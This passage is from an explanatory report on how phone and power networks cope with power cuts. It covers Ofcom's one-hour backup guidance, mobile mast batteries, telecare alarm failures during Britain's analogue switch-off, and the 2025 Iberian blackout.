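The official advice does not require utilities to run everything by hand, even where it refers to three months. An isolated substation can keep using its automatic controls as long as they work without outside connections. Staff then need to cover the parts that have failed and the tasks that used to rely on data from other companies. Manual operation is a realistic way to restore power and look after a small number of vital sites, but it is much less realistic for running everything for months.

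Balancing supply and demand by hand is harder. An alternating-current grid keeps a steady frequency, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, only while generation closely matches demand. Automatic governors at power stations have always made the second-to-second corrections, while control-room engineers adjust the stations' output over minutes. When a few dozen large stations supplied most of a country, an engineer could make those slower adjustments by phone. That is impossible with hundreds of thousands of rooftop solar systems, and most wind and solar farms have no staff on site to take a call.

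Small generators can respond without instructions if their own controls measure the local frequency and adjust their output. The Polish farms kept running without instructions after they lost contact, which helped that day. It would have been a nuisance if the grid had had too much power and the distribution companies had needed to turn the farms down.

The choice of automatic response can also create a common-cause failure. Germany's solar installations once had a standard setting that disconnected them when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This did no harm while there were few of them, but by about 2011 there were so many that a modest surplus of power could have made them all switch off together, causing a sudden shortage. From 2012, Germany had grid companies arrange changes to about 315,000 installations so that they would not all disconnect at the same frequency.

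## 2018 to 2026: how long a British phone must work in a power cut

British phone companies must take "all necessary measures" to ensure uninterrupted access to the police, fire, ambulance and coastguard services. This duty, which came from a 2002 European directive, applies to every technology but does not specify how long a phone must work in a power cut. Copper lines largely met it without extra equipment in the home. For phones that need mains power, the communications regulator, Ofcom, has had to decide how much protection is enough. It supported four hours of backup power in 2008 and one hour from 2011, and it has never set a figure for the mobile masts that many households now depend on in a power cut.

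### From four hours to one

The four-hour battery minimum applied to fibre phones in new housing. By 2011 BT was planning fibre for about four million homes, and companies said batteries that size were expensive to buy and hard to install and maintain. Ofcom's *Guidelines on the use of battery back-up to protect lifeline services* (2011) cut the minimum to one hour but also covered fibre in existing homes. Companies were to provide a battery for every fibre phone line and take extra steps for vulnerable customers.

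Ofcom estimated that a one-hour battery would provide power for about 74% of the time during power cuts, and a four-hour battery for 94%. It chose the one-hour battery, leaving 26% of that time unprotected instead of 6%. It argued that each further hour added less protection than the first, and that people would make many of their emergency calls fairly soon after the power failed. A battery that customers could easily maintain might also protect them better than a larger one they neglected.

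Some companies wanted to let customers choose whether to have a battery. Ofcom refused because an optional battery would not amount to "all necessary measures". It added that even well-informed people can misjudge their own risks.

In 2016 the regulator announced it was withdrawing this guidance. It would instead assess each company's arrangements separately, requiring protection equivalent to that of a traditional phone line. Companies asked what this meant in practice, and in 2018 the regulator described much less protection than a traditional line gave.

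### The four principles of 2018

Ofcom issued the new guidance in October 2018. It is not legally binding, but the regulator considers it when deciding whether a company has met the legal duty, and can fine a company up to 10% of its relevant turnover for a breach. The four principles are:

1. A company should have at least one solution that lets customers reach the emergency services for at least an hour when their home loses power.
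2. The solution should suit the customer's needs, and customers who depend on their landline should get it free.
3. The company should try to identify those customers. It should also make sure that all its customers understand the risk, know who qualifies for free protection and can ask for it.
4. The company should have a process for customers who move house or whose circumstances change.

Customers may depend on their landline because they have no mobile phone, get no usable signal from any network at home, or have a disability that makes the landline their main means of communication. Companies can charge all other customers for a power-cut backup. The backup can be a battery for the broadband equipment or, where there is coverage, a mobile phone. A company that provides a battery should check that the customer has access to a corded phone.

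The protection only has to allow calls to the emergency numbers, 999 and 112. A company can therefore meet the standard with a device that cannot ring a relative or the electricity company. The device also need not support calls for the full hour of protection. KCOM, the phone company in Hull, suggested 20 minutes of calls within the hour, but Ofcom declined to set a figure. The caller must have time to describe the emergency and hear any life-saving advice. Ofcom's enforcement director gave companies the same answer five years later (Strawhorne (2023), in *Ability of customers to contact the emergency services during a power cut*).

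Responsibility is less clear when one company supplies the broadband and another the phone service. Each group tended to argue that the other should protect the customer. Ofcom made both responsible, because the phone company can supply a battery or mobile phone and the network company knows that its connection will stop in a power cut. This avoids a gap in the law, but a customer could still be left unprotected if each company expects the other to act.

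Verizon and Vonage, an internet phone company, thought the guidance was too demanding. They told Ofcom that no other national telecoms regulator required companies to adopt a hardware solution. American companies had to offer eight hours of backup, and later 24, but could charge for it. The British guidance called for only one hour, provided free to the people most likely to need it.

### Who still had a working phone

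The 2018 guidance reversed the policy of giving every fibre customer a battery. Ofcom said the underlying duty was the same but argued that people's habits had changed. By 2017, 94% of adults had a mobile phone, and about 70% of emergency calls came from mobiles. A battery would also not have helped the 68% of people with landlines who had only cordless phones, unless they bought another handset.

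These were good reasons not to put a battery in every home, but they apply less to the approximately two million adults who had a landline and no mobile. Ofcom applied the 68% figure to people who had only a landline, but earlier in the same document it reported that 50% of people in landline-only homes used a cordless phone. The lower figure suggests that about half of these landline-only adults, perhaps a million people, still used a corded phone that would work in a power cut, and so stood to lose the most when the line stopped supplying power.

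The free solution was for this group, so the mistake did not exclude them. But it made the existing protection look less valuable, and the case for a longer minimum look weaker, than they were. In Ofcom's survey, 22% of cordless phone owners also may not have realised that their phone would stop working in a power cut, and the share was higher in homes without a mobile.

### Why the typical power cut is the wrong measure

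According to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2023), the evidence for one hour came from the energy regulator, Ofgem, whose data showed that most power cuts lasted less than an hour. The London Fire Brigade had objected that the average in London was 2.6 hours. Ofcom replied that this figure came partly from news reports, and that electricity companies' records put the London average below 20 minutes. Ofcom had the better data, but an average can hide the long power cuts, which matter most.

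Suppose a village has 100 power cuts over many years. Ninety-nine last 40 minutes, and one, after a storm, lasts 72 hours. A one-hour battery outlasts 99 of the 100 cuts but covers only 67 of the 138 hours without power. The other 71 hours are all in the long cut, when roads may be blocked and homes are getting cold.

Long power cuts are not that rare either. Dumfries and Galloway Council, in rural Scotland, used Ofgem data from Ofcom's December 2023 consultation, *Resilience guidance and mobile RAN power back up*, to calculate that 35% of the power cuts recorded in 2022/23 lasted more than an hour.

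The Joint Radio Company, which manages radio spectrum for energy companies, told Ofcom in 2018 that an emergency could happen long after the power failed, for example because of the cold or a fire started by a candle. Ofcom expected people to call early in a power cut, which is reasonable for a fall on dark stairs but much less so for someone whose house has had no heating for two days.

Several people and organisations asked for longer minimums, ranging from two to 48 hours. The Communications Consumer Panel, an advisory body, wanted at least eight hours for the customers most at risk, partly because a power cut can begin in the middle of the night. British and European standards already required telecare alarms to have 24 hours of battery power.

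Ofcom had practical reasons to resist requiring longer-lasting batteries. They are usually bulkier, and Virgin Media's trials suggested that some customers would turn one down even if they needed it. Customers who can switch the battery off between calls might also spread an hour of battery life over days, though they couldn't receive calls while it was off.

Ofcom expected companies to provide more than an hour of backup power for households with a history of long power cuts. BT objected that this was disproportionate and that the electricity companies were responsible for such cuts. The larger problem is that past power cuts are a poor guide to where the next severe storm will hit. Ofcom accepted that companies could not predict exceptional power cuts or protect everyone in them, so its guidance largely did not cover the worst cases.

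### Storm Arwen

This happened on 26 November 2021, when Storm Arwen brought down power lines across Scotland and northern England. More than a million customers lost electricity, according to Ofgem's later review, and almost 4,000 were without it for over a week. Over 74,000 were cut off for more than 48 hours, according to Ofcom's *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), a technical report on masts and their radio equipment (the radio access network, or RAN).

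A one-hour battery would have covered about 2% of a 48-hour power cut, and even the four-hour battery of 2008 would have made little difference to those 74,000 customers. Not counting the first hour for each customer, they were without power for a combined total of at least 3.5 million hours.

The same power cuts disrupted thousands of mobile sites across all four national networks. Many people therefore lost the mobile signal that was supposed to make a battery unnecessary. Copper lines that the storm had not cut could still work for as long as the exchange's backup power lasted.

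Storm Arwen only partly tested the 2018 guidance because many homes still had copper lines, but it slowed the replacement of those lines. In March 2022 BT paused its digital phone rollout for customers who did not want to switch, and admitted that it had underestimated the disruption. It said that before resuming it would develop better protection against power cuts, including longer-lasting batteries and hybrid phones, which have their own battery and use a mobile network when the broadband fails.

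That July, Ofcom began checking how companies were following its guidance. It gathered information from more than 30 companies and closed the exercise a year later without a formal investigation (Ofcom, *Compliance monitoring programme into access to emergency services during power outages*, 2022). Some companies improved their arrangements in response. However, a company could pass by meeting the one-hour standard, so the result offered little reassurance about another storm like Arwen.

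### When the mast loses power too

A hybrid phone works without broadband or mains power in the home, but it still needs a mobile mast with electricity. In October 2024, Ofcom collected data on the location and backup power of the four networks' masts and modelled a nationwide power cut. About 20% of sites could run for at least an hour, and only 5% for six hours or more. Some operators had batteries at all their sites, but these might last only 10 to 15 minutes.

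In Ofcom's model, about two-thirds of the population could still make an emergency call in a power cut of up to about an hour. This proportion is much higher than the share of masts with backup because masts' coverage areas overlap and a phone can use any available network to call 999. The other third is roughly ten million homes and businesses. Ofcom also calculated how many people could call after six hours, but removed the figure from the published report to protect the operators' commercial information.

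The estimate is rough. In a local power cut, some phones could connect to a mast outside the affected area, so the model may underestimate coverage during most ordinary faults. But it also assumed that the remaining masts would work normally, although many more people would be trying to use them. It measured coverage at buildings, so it is little help in judging coverage for somebody stranded on a rural road.

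A mobile phone that loses its own network may still be able to call 999 on another, but it cannot make or receive ordinary calls and texts or use the emergency text service. This means that relatives and telecare centres cannot ring it.

The 2018 guidance treats people as protected if they have a mobile phone they can use and a signal at home. For roughly a third of the population, a widespread power cut could remove both the broadband phone and the mobile signal within about an hour, which is a common-cause failure. The Joint Radio Company raised this objection with Ofcom in 2018, when it asked how long masts with backup power would last. Ofcom pointed to overlapping coverage and emergency roaming, and said that mobile network resilience was outside the scope of the guidance.

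### The price of keeping masts on

Ofcom estimated the cost of giving every mast on all four networks a minimum amount of battery power. The estimates are in 2024 prices and include several years of running costs and replacement batteries.

| Minimum backup at every mast | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | £250 million to £500 million |
| 1 hour | £1.1 billion to £2.2 billion |
| 2 hours | £1.7 billion to £3.4 billion |
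| 4 hours | £2.2 billion to £4.4 billion |

Four hours of backup would cost only twice as much as one, so a one-hour minimum is poor value if crews have to visit every site anyway. A cheaper option would protect just enough masts for almost everyone to reach 999 on some network for four hours. Ofcom estimated the cost at about £1 billion, or roughly £31 for each of the country's 32 million homes and businesses. The operators could divide the work by area, or one of them could become a "network of last resort" for everybody's emergency calls.

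Even four hours is short compared with the power cuts caused by Storm Arwen. A generator could run a site for about three days. Ofcom estimated that it would cost £55,000 over the site's life, but based that figure on American costs from 2014. Busy sites would use the fuel faster, and some sites have no room for a generator or cannot support its weight.

The operators objected to a general requirement for backup power. ISPreview's *UK Broadband and Mobile Providers Balk at Ofcom's Call for Battery Backup* (2024) quotes BT as unable to see what an hour of backup would achieve in cities, where most power cuts affect a single site and neighbouring masts overlap. Virgin Media O2 said an hour at every mast would be disproportionately costly, and that the early estimates were made without a full audit of what its sites could hold. Others warned of theft and fire, and Vodafone noted that the masts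 with spare space were not always the ones that needed batteries.

These objections are reasons not to treat every mast alike, but they are much weaker against protecting isolated rural masts, where a power cut is likely to last longer and no neighbouring mast can take over. Vodafone itself said such sites should be the priority and that it already gave them longer backup.

Other governments have divided the cost differently. After a storm in 2011 left 40,000 people without mobile service, Norway required two hours of backup power at masts, or four in more rural areas, and made the operators pay. Australia offers grants for at least 12 hours at selected sites, mostly in places exposed to bushfires and other disasters. Switzerland has considered requiring up to 72 hours, possibly while restricting what people could use their phones for.

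### Guidance without a number

Ofcom sent its findings to the government in December 2024 and told a member of parliament the following month that it had left ministers to weigh the costs and benefits. In May 2026, another member asked what share of rural masts had backup power. Ofcom had collected data on the masts 19 months earlier, but the minister replied that the government did not hold such detailed information (Narayan (2026), in *Mobile Phones*).

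On 16 June 2026, Ofcom revised its guidance on network resilience to cover masts. Under the revised guidance, operators should keep assessing their risks and invest in proportion to them, which could include considering communities especially vulnerable to the loss of a mast. Where possible, they should prevent the loss of mains power or accurate time from stopping a site "for a significant period of time", as quoted in ISPreview's *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026).

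There is no minimum number of hours, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out in Osborne Clarke's *Telecoms* (2026). Ofcom's expectations and normal industry practice now vary widely along the path of a call:

| Part of the network | Expected or normal backup |
|---|---|
| Phone of a landline-dependent customer | At least 1 hour |
| Newly installed street cabinet | About 4 hours |
| Mobile mast | No set time |
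| Core network site | 5 days |

A street cabinet may have three hours of power left when the battery in a customer's home runs out. Customers who use a mobile phone as their backup depend on the only part of the network that has no required minimum running time in a power cut.

Ofcom could have set different minimum backup times for different places, as Norway did. A single national minimum would ignore the different risks facing a mast in a city and one at the end of a glen, and could divert money from the rural site to the urban one. Without such minimums, an operator can comply by assessing its risks carefully and concluding that longer backup would be disproportionate, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it was right. American aviation officials had avoided this problem by specifying what a pilot should still be able to do after losing GPS.

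Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 29 June that investment in mast backup was expensive and depended more on government policy than on companies' willingness. This is fair, since the government would have to approve a bill of £1 billion or more. It also means that neither Ofcom nor the government has said how long a British mobile phone should work in a power cut.

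### Eight hours in New Zealand

New Zealand's 111 Contact Code, named after the country's emergency number, set a longer minimum of eight hours for the home when it took effect in 2021. The Commerce Commission, the telecoms regulator, wrote the code under a law that also prohibits companies from refusing or ending service because a customer is vulnerable.

To qualify, a customer must be at particular risk of needing the emergency services, for example because of a known medical condition, and have no other way of calling 111 that would work for the full eight hours of a power cut. The phone company must then supply one free, such as a battery or a suitable mobile phone. Copper lines powered from the exchange do not need this protection.

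Britain and New Zealand each protect some people whom the other would miss. A healthy person without a mobile counts as dependent on the landline in Britain, but may not meet New Zealand's test of particular risk. Someone with a serious heart condition and an old mobile that holds its charge for three hours could qualify in New Zealand, but might get nothing free in Britain because the mobile counts as another way to call for help.

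New Zealand's rule is better designed in one respect, because it takes into account how long the alternative will last. A British phone company trying to work this out could test the customer's mobile handset and look up the signal at the address on Ofcom's coverage checker, but it could not look up how long the nearest mast would run without mains power, because Ofcom treats that information as commercially confidential.

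## 2023 to January 2027: alarms, forgotten lines and the closure of Britain's analogue phone network

Ofcom's one-hour standard gives free protection only to customers whose phone company knows they depend on their landline. In 2023, two Virgin Media customers died several days after their telecare alarms stopped working, which happened after their analogue lines were closed. Nobody has formally linked the deaths to the alarms, and the company denies a connection. But the deaths led the government to seek stronger safeguards, and the industry later postponed the closure of the old network from the end of 2025 to 31 January 2027. Since then, phone companies have had to find out what their customers plug into millions of old lines.

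### The case for closing it

BT can buy spare parts for its ageing network equipment only on the grey market, outside the manufacturers' own sales channels, according to *Navigating the PSTN switch-off* (Passmore, 2025), a set of slides for BT customers. The slides call this a potential security weakness, presumably because a buyer can't be sure who has handled the parts.

Ofcom's figures support BT's case against the old network, although BT sells the replacement services and so has an interest in making the old one look bad. Companies reported 20% more PSTN incidents in 2023 than the year before, and customers lost 60% more hours of service, according to figures quoted by Blackshaw (2024) in *All-IP Briefing*. Customers therefore lost about a third more hours per incident. Ofcom blamed the same ageing equipment and shortage of skills that it had reported in 2018. In 2024 the number of significant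 incidents rose by another 45%, according to ISPreview. Customers were leaving the network throughout this period, so incidents per line rose even faster.

In the year to September 2025, companies reported 616 failures of all kinds across Britain's phone and broadband networks, down from 1,518. Ofcom (2026) attributes much of the fall to the shrinking of the PSTN. An old exchange now cuts off fewer people when it fails, so the company often doesn't have to report the failure. The total can therefore fall even if the remaining equipment is getting worse.

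BT's case for closing the PSTN also cites the fault rate of broadband over copper, which has had about 50% more faults per connection than broadband over full fibre. That is a reason to replace the wires, but closing the PSTN means switching off the old telephone equipment in more than 5,000 exchanges, and many of the copper wires will stay in use for broadband and for phone calls carried over it. Worn-out exchange equipment is a good reason to replace that equipment, but it doesn't explain why the phone company should stop sending power down the wire.

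### How an alarm call can fail

A telecare alarm usually consists of a pendant and a base unit that plugs into the phone socket. When the user presses the pendant, the base unit takes over the line and dials a monitoring centre, where equipment answers with a tone. The base unit sends a series of tones that identify the user and the type of alarm, and the centre acknowledges them. An operator can then talk to the user through a loudspeaker in the base unit.

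The PSTN delivers those tones with steady timing and little distortion. VoIP splits the sound into packets, each typically holding about a fiftieth of a second, and some systems compress it in ways designed for speech. If a packet arrives late or not at all, software fills the gap with an estimate of the missing sound. A listener may not notice, but the centre's equipment may reject a tone that is too short or distorted. Extra delay can also cause one machine to time out before it receives the other's reply. Switching off compression removes one cause of failure but does not recover lost packets.

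*Closing the Gaps*, a policy article from the consumer organisation Which?, collects failure rates from tests of analogue alarms on digital lines. The telecare industry's trade body reports that 2.3% to 3.4% of calls fail, the consultancy FarrPoint estimates 5%, and some cases have reached 11.5%. None of these figures comes with a failure rate for the same alarms on copper, so they don't show how much of the problem is new. Which? also says that each percentage point represents hundreds of thousands of households. It appears to have confused households with calls, since only about 1.8 million households have telecare and one household can make many calls.

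The risk to a user depends on why calls fail. Many alarms redial after a failed call. If each call had an independent 5% chance of failing, three attempts would all fail about once in 8,000 emergencies. But if the phone company's equipment distorts the tones in the same way every time, the second and third calls will fail too, which is known as a common-cause failure. When failures have a common cause, a successful test call from a particular home is much more reassuring than a low national failure rate.

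In a power cut, an alarm's 24-hour battery was enough on a copper line, but over broadband the alarm also needs the router. If the router's battery lasts one hour, the alarm could spend the other 23 hours switched on with no way to call anyone.

### Two deaths and a pause

One of the two customers died in June, six to eight days after their device failed, and the other in November, four to six days after theirs did. The Financial Times obtained these details through a freedom of information request, according to Comms Business' *Details emerge on incidents that halted digital switchover*. That article's opening dates the line closures to late in the year, which fits only the November death. Which? confirms that both deaths were in 2023. The November and December dates in Ofcom's account appear to be when Virgin Media reported its serious incidents to the regulator.

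Virgin Media O2 said it had no reason to believe the disconnections played any role in the deaths. It had not supplied the alarms, and both customers had underlying health conditions. The government said it had no information on whether the failures had contributed. A broken alarm harms its user only if they need help while it is broken, so establishing a link would require evidence that the person tried to call for help, or would have, and that help could have arrived in time. Which? says the two people died "when their telecare devices failed", but this wording suggests a closer connection than the evidence supports.

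The government concluded that the process was unsafe without settling the cause. Ministers met Virgin Media O2's chief executive and Ofcom after the second death, and phone companies paused non-voluntary migrations, which move customers who have not agreed to switch. On 18 December 2023 the largest companies signed the PSTN charter. They promised not to move telecare users without confirmation that they had a compatible, working alarm, and to develop backup power lasting longer than Ofcom's one-hour minimum. Seven more companies joined in March 2024.

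In May 2024 the industry moved the final closure to 31 January 2027. Blackshaw, who ran BT's wholesale migration, presented the date as a compromise between replacing failing equipment urgently and allowing time to build safeguards. One safeguard was a process called Prove Telecare, meant to check that an alarm works before and after the line changes. BT kept urging business customers to leave the analogue network by December 2025.

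In November 2024 the companies and the government also agreed a checklist for resuming non-voluntary migrations. By then the old network had become less reliable, so the delay created a risk for the people it was meant to protect, because an alarm on a copper line does not work while the exchange is out of order.

### The fine for Virgin Media

Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 December 2023 and fined Virgin Media £23.8 million almost two years later. The penalty would have been £34 million without a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling. The money goes to the Treasury, not to the customers. Ofcom (2025) found two serious failures between August 2022 and December 2023:

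- Virgin Media did not properly identify and record which customers had telecare, so many went through the migration without the right support.
- It disconnected known telecare customers who had not responded to its messages, although it was aware of the risk. Their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre while the line was off.

The second failure put thousands of people at direct risk. The BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* reports that neither Ofcom nor Virgin Media has published the exact number of people or how long the disconnections lasted. Virgin Media told the BBC that most of its migrations had gone smoothly and that it had fixed the problems Ofcom identified.

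Disconnecting a line to prompt a reply works with people who use it every day but is dangerous for telecare users, who may have ignored the letters because of dementia or illness and may not pick up the phone for weeks. Virgin Media has since contacted 42,991 telecare customers it had identified. It now keeps trying to reach those who don't respond instead of cutting them off, and is working with councils on what to do about anyone who still hasn't responded when the old network closes.

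Ofcom fined Virgin Media for breaking a rule that requires companies to follow their own policies on vulnerable customers. It had also been investigating whether the company took "all necessary measures" to keep the emergency services within reach. It prioritised the rule on vulnerable customers and made no finding on emergency access, according to its *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023), a case page updated until January 2026. The decision therefore gives other companies little guidance on what the emergency-access duty requires when they move a customer off copper. Ofcom had used that duty to fine Vonage £700,000 in a separate case.

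### Alarms that nobody has registered

Ofcom found weaknesses at BT too. In February 2026, more than two years after the charter, it raised concerns about a campaign in which BT phoned customers to arrange their switch. Staff could wrongly record whether a customer had telecare, and BT could restore service slowly or inconsistently if an alarm stopped working afterwards. BT added system alerts, staff training and checks after each move, and Ofcom closed the case in September (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users*). The last changes were due by the end of November, two months before the closure.

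Asking customers whether they use telecare is unreliable, because they may not think of a pendant alarm as part of their phone service. It is better to check a phone company's records for calls to monitoring centres, or to match them against lists of users from councils and telecare providers. But this misses alarms that people buy privately and set up to ring a relative or neighbour, since those calls look like ordinary personal calls in the company's records.

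People were still buying analogue alarms well after August 2024, when ministers wrote to telecare providers asking them to stop selling them. Ministers repeated the request in February 2025. Which? later found that three of seven of the largest providers still sold analogue alarms and monitoring to consumers. It also found unmonitored analogue alarms on online marketplaces, where some listings warned about the switch-off. The trade body's quality scheme forbids these sales, but membership is voluntary.

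Landlords are another source of missing information, because sheltered housing may have one alarm system connected to pull cords in dozens of flats. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) published its guidance for housing providers in England, *Telecare and the digital switchover*, on 8 October 2026, less than four months before the closure.

### What else is on the line?

Phone companies know where a line goes and who pays for it, but usually not what the customer has connected to it. In an office block, the landlord may pay for a line that serves a lift phone, while one contractor maintains the lift and another maintains the alarm. If the building is sold, the new owner may inherit a monthly charge for a line whose purpose nobody remembers.

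Passmore lists flood-defence sensors, roadside equipment, door entry systems, security cameras, electronic tags for offenders and ships in dock among the things that use analogue lines. *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to make digital* (Jackson, 2026) adds fire alarm panels, automatic gates and building energy controls. Openreach, the BT company that runs most of Britain's phone lines, says these remaining connections are among the hardest to move.

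Call records can help an owner identify equipment that dials regularly, such as a sensor that reports each night, but they are less useful for a lift phone that nobody has needed for years. Unplugging an unidentified line and waiting for a complaint fails, as disconnection did with telecare users, because the people who depend on an emergency line may not discover that it is dead until an emergency. To be certain what a line serves, somebody has to trace the cable to the equipment and test it.

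Finding and replacing old lines takes a long time, even for an organisation that takes the problem seriously. The Fire and Rescue Service began preparing about six years before the closure and found more than 5,000 analogue and ISDN lines to replace. ISDN (Integrated Services Digital Network) is an older digital phone service that carries several calls at once, often for a switchboard. One of the service's senior officers called the work "quite complicated" but was very confident of finishing by the deadline (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach warn UK emergency services and public sector at risk*).

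Other organisations started much later. After Ofcom published its 2024 figures, ISPreview reported that BT had found 60% of its customers who ran critical national infrastructure still had no strategy for moving. On 25 November 2026, just over nine weeks before the closure, about 44,000 ISDN and multiline services remained. A multiline service groups several analogue lines for one customer. Some of the 44,000 supported equipment in hospitals, prisons, councils and emergency services.

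Some alarms and lift phones now use 2G mobile connections, but the government's overview page *Telecommunications Modernisation* explains that operators are retiring 2G as well. An owner who moves a lift phone from a forgotten copper line to 2G will have to replace it again when 2G closes.

### Six voluntary commitments

The government's answer for critical infrastructure is a voluntary charter, published as DSIT's *Telecoms Modernisation* and updated in May 2026. Phone companies that sign it promise to:

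1. Set up a way to identify customers with critical infrastructure, and tell them that the old network is closing.
2. Give those customers a named contact, and help them find the lines they use and suitable replacements.
3. Help customers and equipment makers test devices on the digital network or on a temporary product.
4. Give notice before ending a service, and end it without consent only after trying every way to reach the customer, up to the most senior staff.
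5. Alert the government if a customer doesn't respond or agree, and allow time for officials to step in before moving the line.
6. Explain on request how the network will cope with a power cut, and discuss ways to improve on that.

BT, Immervox, KCOM, Virgin Media O2 and VodafoneThree have signed all six. Openreach is committed only to the third, fourth and fifth, because it sells to phone companies and does not deal directly with their customers.

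The fourth and fifth commitments are the most useful, because they give someone outside the phone company a chance to notice a mistake before the company cuts a line off. A hospital manager who ignores a letter from BT may answer a call from the health department. But the charter covers only services whose loss could cause death or injury, and it relies on customers to identify their critical lines, which they cannot do for lines they have forgotten.

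DSIT also says that a routine phone line may not count as critical if the site has wider backups. This is sensible only if the backups are independent, and a water company's mobiles and internet phones are not independent in a long power cut.

The sixth commitment leaves customers to supply and maintain power for their own devices. They already did this for fire alarm panels and pumping station controls, but they may now also need batteries for the router and any adapter between it and the old equipment. Some analogue devices took all their power from the line, so their owners now have to provide electricity, perhaps on a riverbank or at a remote roadside.

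### Keeping the copper and replacing the exchange

BT and Openreach have built temporary services for customers who can't yet move to broadband calls. One is BT's Pre-Digital Phone Line, which connects customers to a gateway in the exchange over an Openreach copper connection called SOTAP Analogue and still supplies power down the line. BT also sells it to other phone companies. The customer's phone or alarm stays plugged into the same wall socket, and no engineer has to visit. Most older devices should work, but Blackshaw warns that the service doesn't exactly copy the PSTN and that customers should test their equipment. BT offers free testing at a laboratory near Ipswich. The line doesn't carry broadband and can't replace ISDN.

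These products show that Britain could have closed its worn-out exchanges without ending line power at the same time. A company could have kept the copper and a gateway for every customer who depended on a landline, until fibre replaced the copper. This would have been expensive, because the company would have had to maintain the copper and its exchange buildings alongside the fibre network, and the wires would have kept developing faults. It would also only have postponed the loss of line power, because optical fibre cannot supply enough power for an ordinary phone. BT treats the Pre-Digital Phone Line as a temporary service for customers who have yet to move to broadband calls.

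### Emergency Voice Access

Emergency Voice Access (EVAc) is for customers who have not moved off the analogue network by the deadline. Openreach announced a trial of the service in the Salisbury and Mildenhall exchange areas from 3 August 2026. ISPreview's *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off* (2026) describes it as a much more restricted version of the Pre-Digital Phone Line. It provides voice calls with fewer features. Openreach's briefing does not limit EVAc, despite its name, to calls to the emergency services.

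EVAc almost certainly supplies line power too. Openreach designed it for people who haven't replied to their phone company, so it has to work without new equipment in the home, including for people with a corded phone. Someone who ignores every letter may therefore still have a phone that works in a power cut in February 2027, while a neighbour who switched on time may have one that stops working when the router loses power.

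The original plan was to remove broadband from these lines before moving them to EVAc. In September, Openreach agreed to keep it running "where technically possible". It also set the monthly price to phone companies at £35 (£420 a year) for a basic line and £38.60 for a premium one, before tax, according to *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (Jackson, 2026). These charges give phone companies a strong incentive to finish moving customers off analogue lines, but companies that pass them on may be billing people who failed to respond because they were ill or confused.

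| | Pre-Digital Phone Line | Emergency Voice Access | Phone over broadband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Customers who can't yet use broadband calls | Single lines left after the deadline | Everyone else |
| Line power | Yes | Almost certainly | No |
| Broadband | No | Where technically possible | Yes |
| Alarms and lift phones | Most, after testing | Not supported | Compatible ones |
| ISDN replacement | No | No | Yes, with suitable equipment |

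ISDN and multiline services cannot use EVAc, so they face disconnection. It is less clear what will happen to a business with one ordinary line. Jackson reported in September that business lines would not get the same protection as consumer lines, but in October and November he described EVAc as covering most of the remaining lines and named only ISDN and multiline services as incompatible. The later reports are probably more reliable, but they are not certain enough for a business to rely on for an alarm.

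The trial also excludes lines that a phone company has marked as serving critical infrastructure or a vulnerable customer, because other procedures apply to them. This protects people whose details are correct, but if nobody has recorded a telecare alarm, Openreach could unknowingly move its line to EVAc. ISPreview says EVAc won't carry critical alarm or lift signals. The user would still hear a dial tone and reasonably assume that everything was fine, so the problem would be harder to notice than a completely dead line.

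Openreach has not committed to keeping EVAc for any fixed period. ISPreview expects it to be short-lived, partly because BT plans to close exchange buildings.

### The last million lines

The number of lines on Openreach's old network fell quickly in the spring of 2026 and more slowly after that.

| Date in 2026 | Lines left | Business premises among them |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 2.5 million | About 500,000 |
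| July | 1.5 million | 350,000 |
| 30 October | About 1 million | About 300,000 |
| 25 November | Under 1 million | Not published |

Openreach's regional figures for October add up to 1.09 million lines still on the old network, including about 250,000 in London and the South East and 113,000 in Scotland. Between July and October, the number of business premises fell by only 14%, while the other lines fell by nearly 40%. This fits Openreach's claim that the easy moves are mostly over. At the July to October pace, more than half a million lines would still be on the old network on 31 January. Phone companies may speed up as the deadline approaches, but Virgin Media got into trouble by moving customers in a hurry.

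Ian Murray, the telecoms minister, wrote to the heads of the main companies on 30 November to ask for assurance that they would complete the switch-off safely. According to his letter, reproduced in *Telecoms Minister urges UK providers to complete analogue phone switch-off safely* (Jackson, 2026), the industry had moved more than 96% of 35.2 million landlines. That leaves fewer than 1.4 million across all networks. Since Openreach had just under a million, several hundred thousand may be on the networks of Virgin Media O2 and KCOM, which are due to close later in 2027.

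Murray acknowledged that the remaining customers may include some of the most vulnerable. He expected companies to keep contacting people in different ways and to offer free engineering help and free batteries where needed. He also expected Ofcom to act against companies that failed to protect vulnerable customers, particularly those that had not signed the charters. Ofcom cannot fine a company for breaking a voluntary charter, but it can enforce the binding rules on vulnerable customers and emergency access, as it did with Virgin Media and Vonage.

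As of early December 2026, the closure date has not changed and Openreach has ruled out another delay. Households with a single line will have EVAc if they miss the deadline, while organisations with ISDN or multiline services have until 31 January 2027 to find and replace them.

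## April 2025: the Iberian blackout and Europe's plan to end copper by 2035

Spain had almost finished retiring its copper phone network when its entire mainland lost electricity on 28 April 2025. La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, put the collapse at 12:33. Portugal's grid, which is connected to Spain's, also went down. Telefónica, the former state phone company, closed its last copper exchanges about a month later. The blackout therefore tested the fibre and mobile networks that had replaced copper, with very little of the old network left as a backup.

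Euronews (2025) reported that Spain lost 15 gigawatts, about 60% of its supply, in five seconds, and that power had fully returned by the early hours of the next day. Spanish investigators found no sign of sabotage by foreign hackers. The final European technical report attributed the blackout to a combination of technical faults that began in Spain, according to the Portuguese government's *Blackout* (2026). Phone companies had lost only mains power, with no storm damage to repair or intruders to remove, so the day was an unusually clear test of how their networks cope without it.

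### The batteries run down

Mobile masts switched to their batteries at once. In Portugal these last between two and eight hours, and diesel generators support the most important sites, according to *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, an article from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. The power failed at 11:33 in Lisbon, which is an hour behind Madrid, so the batteries would have run out between about 13:30 and 19:30.

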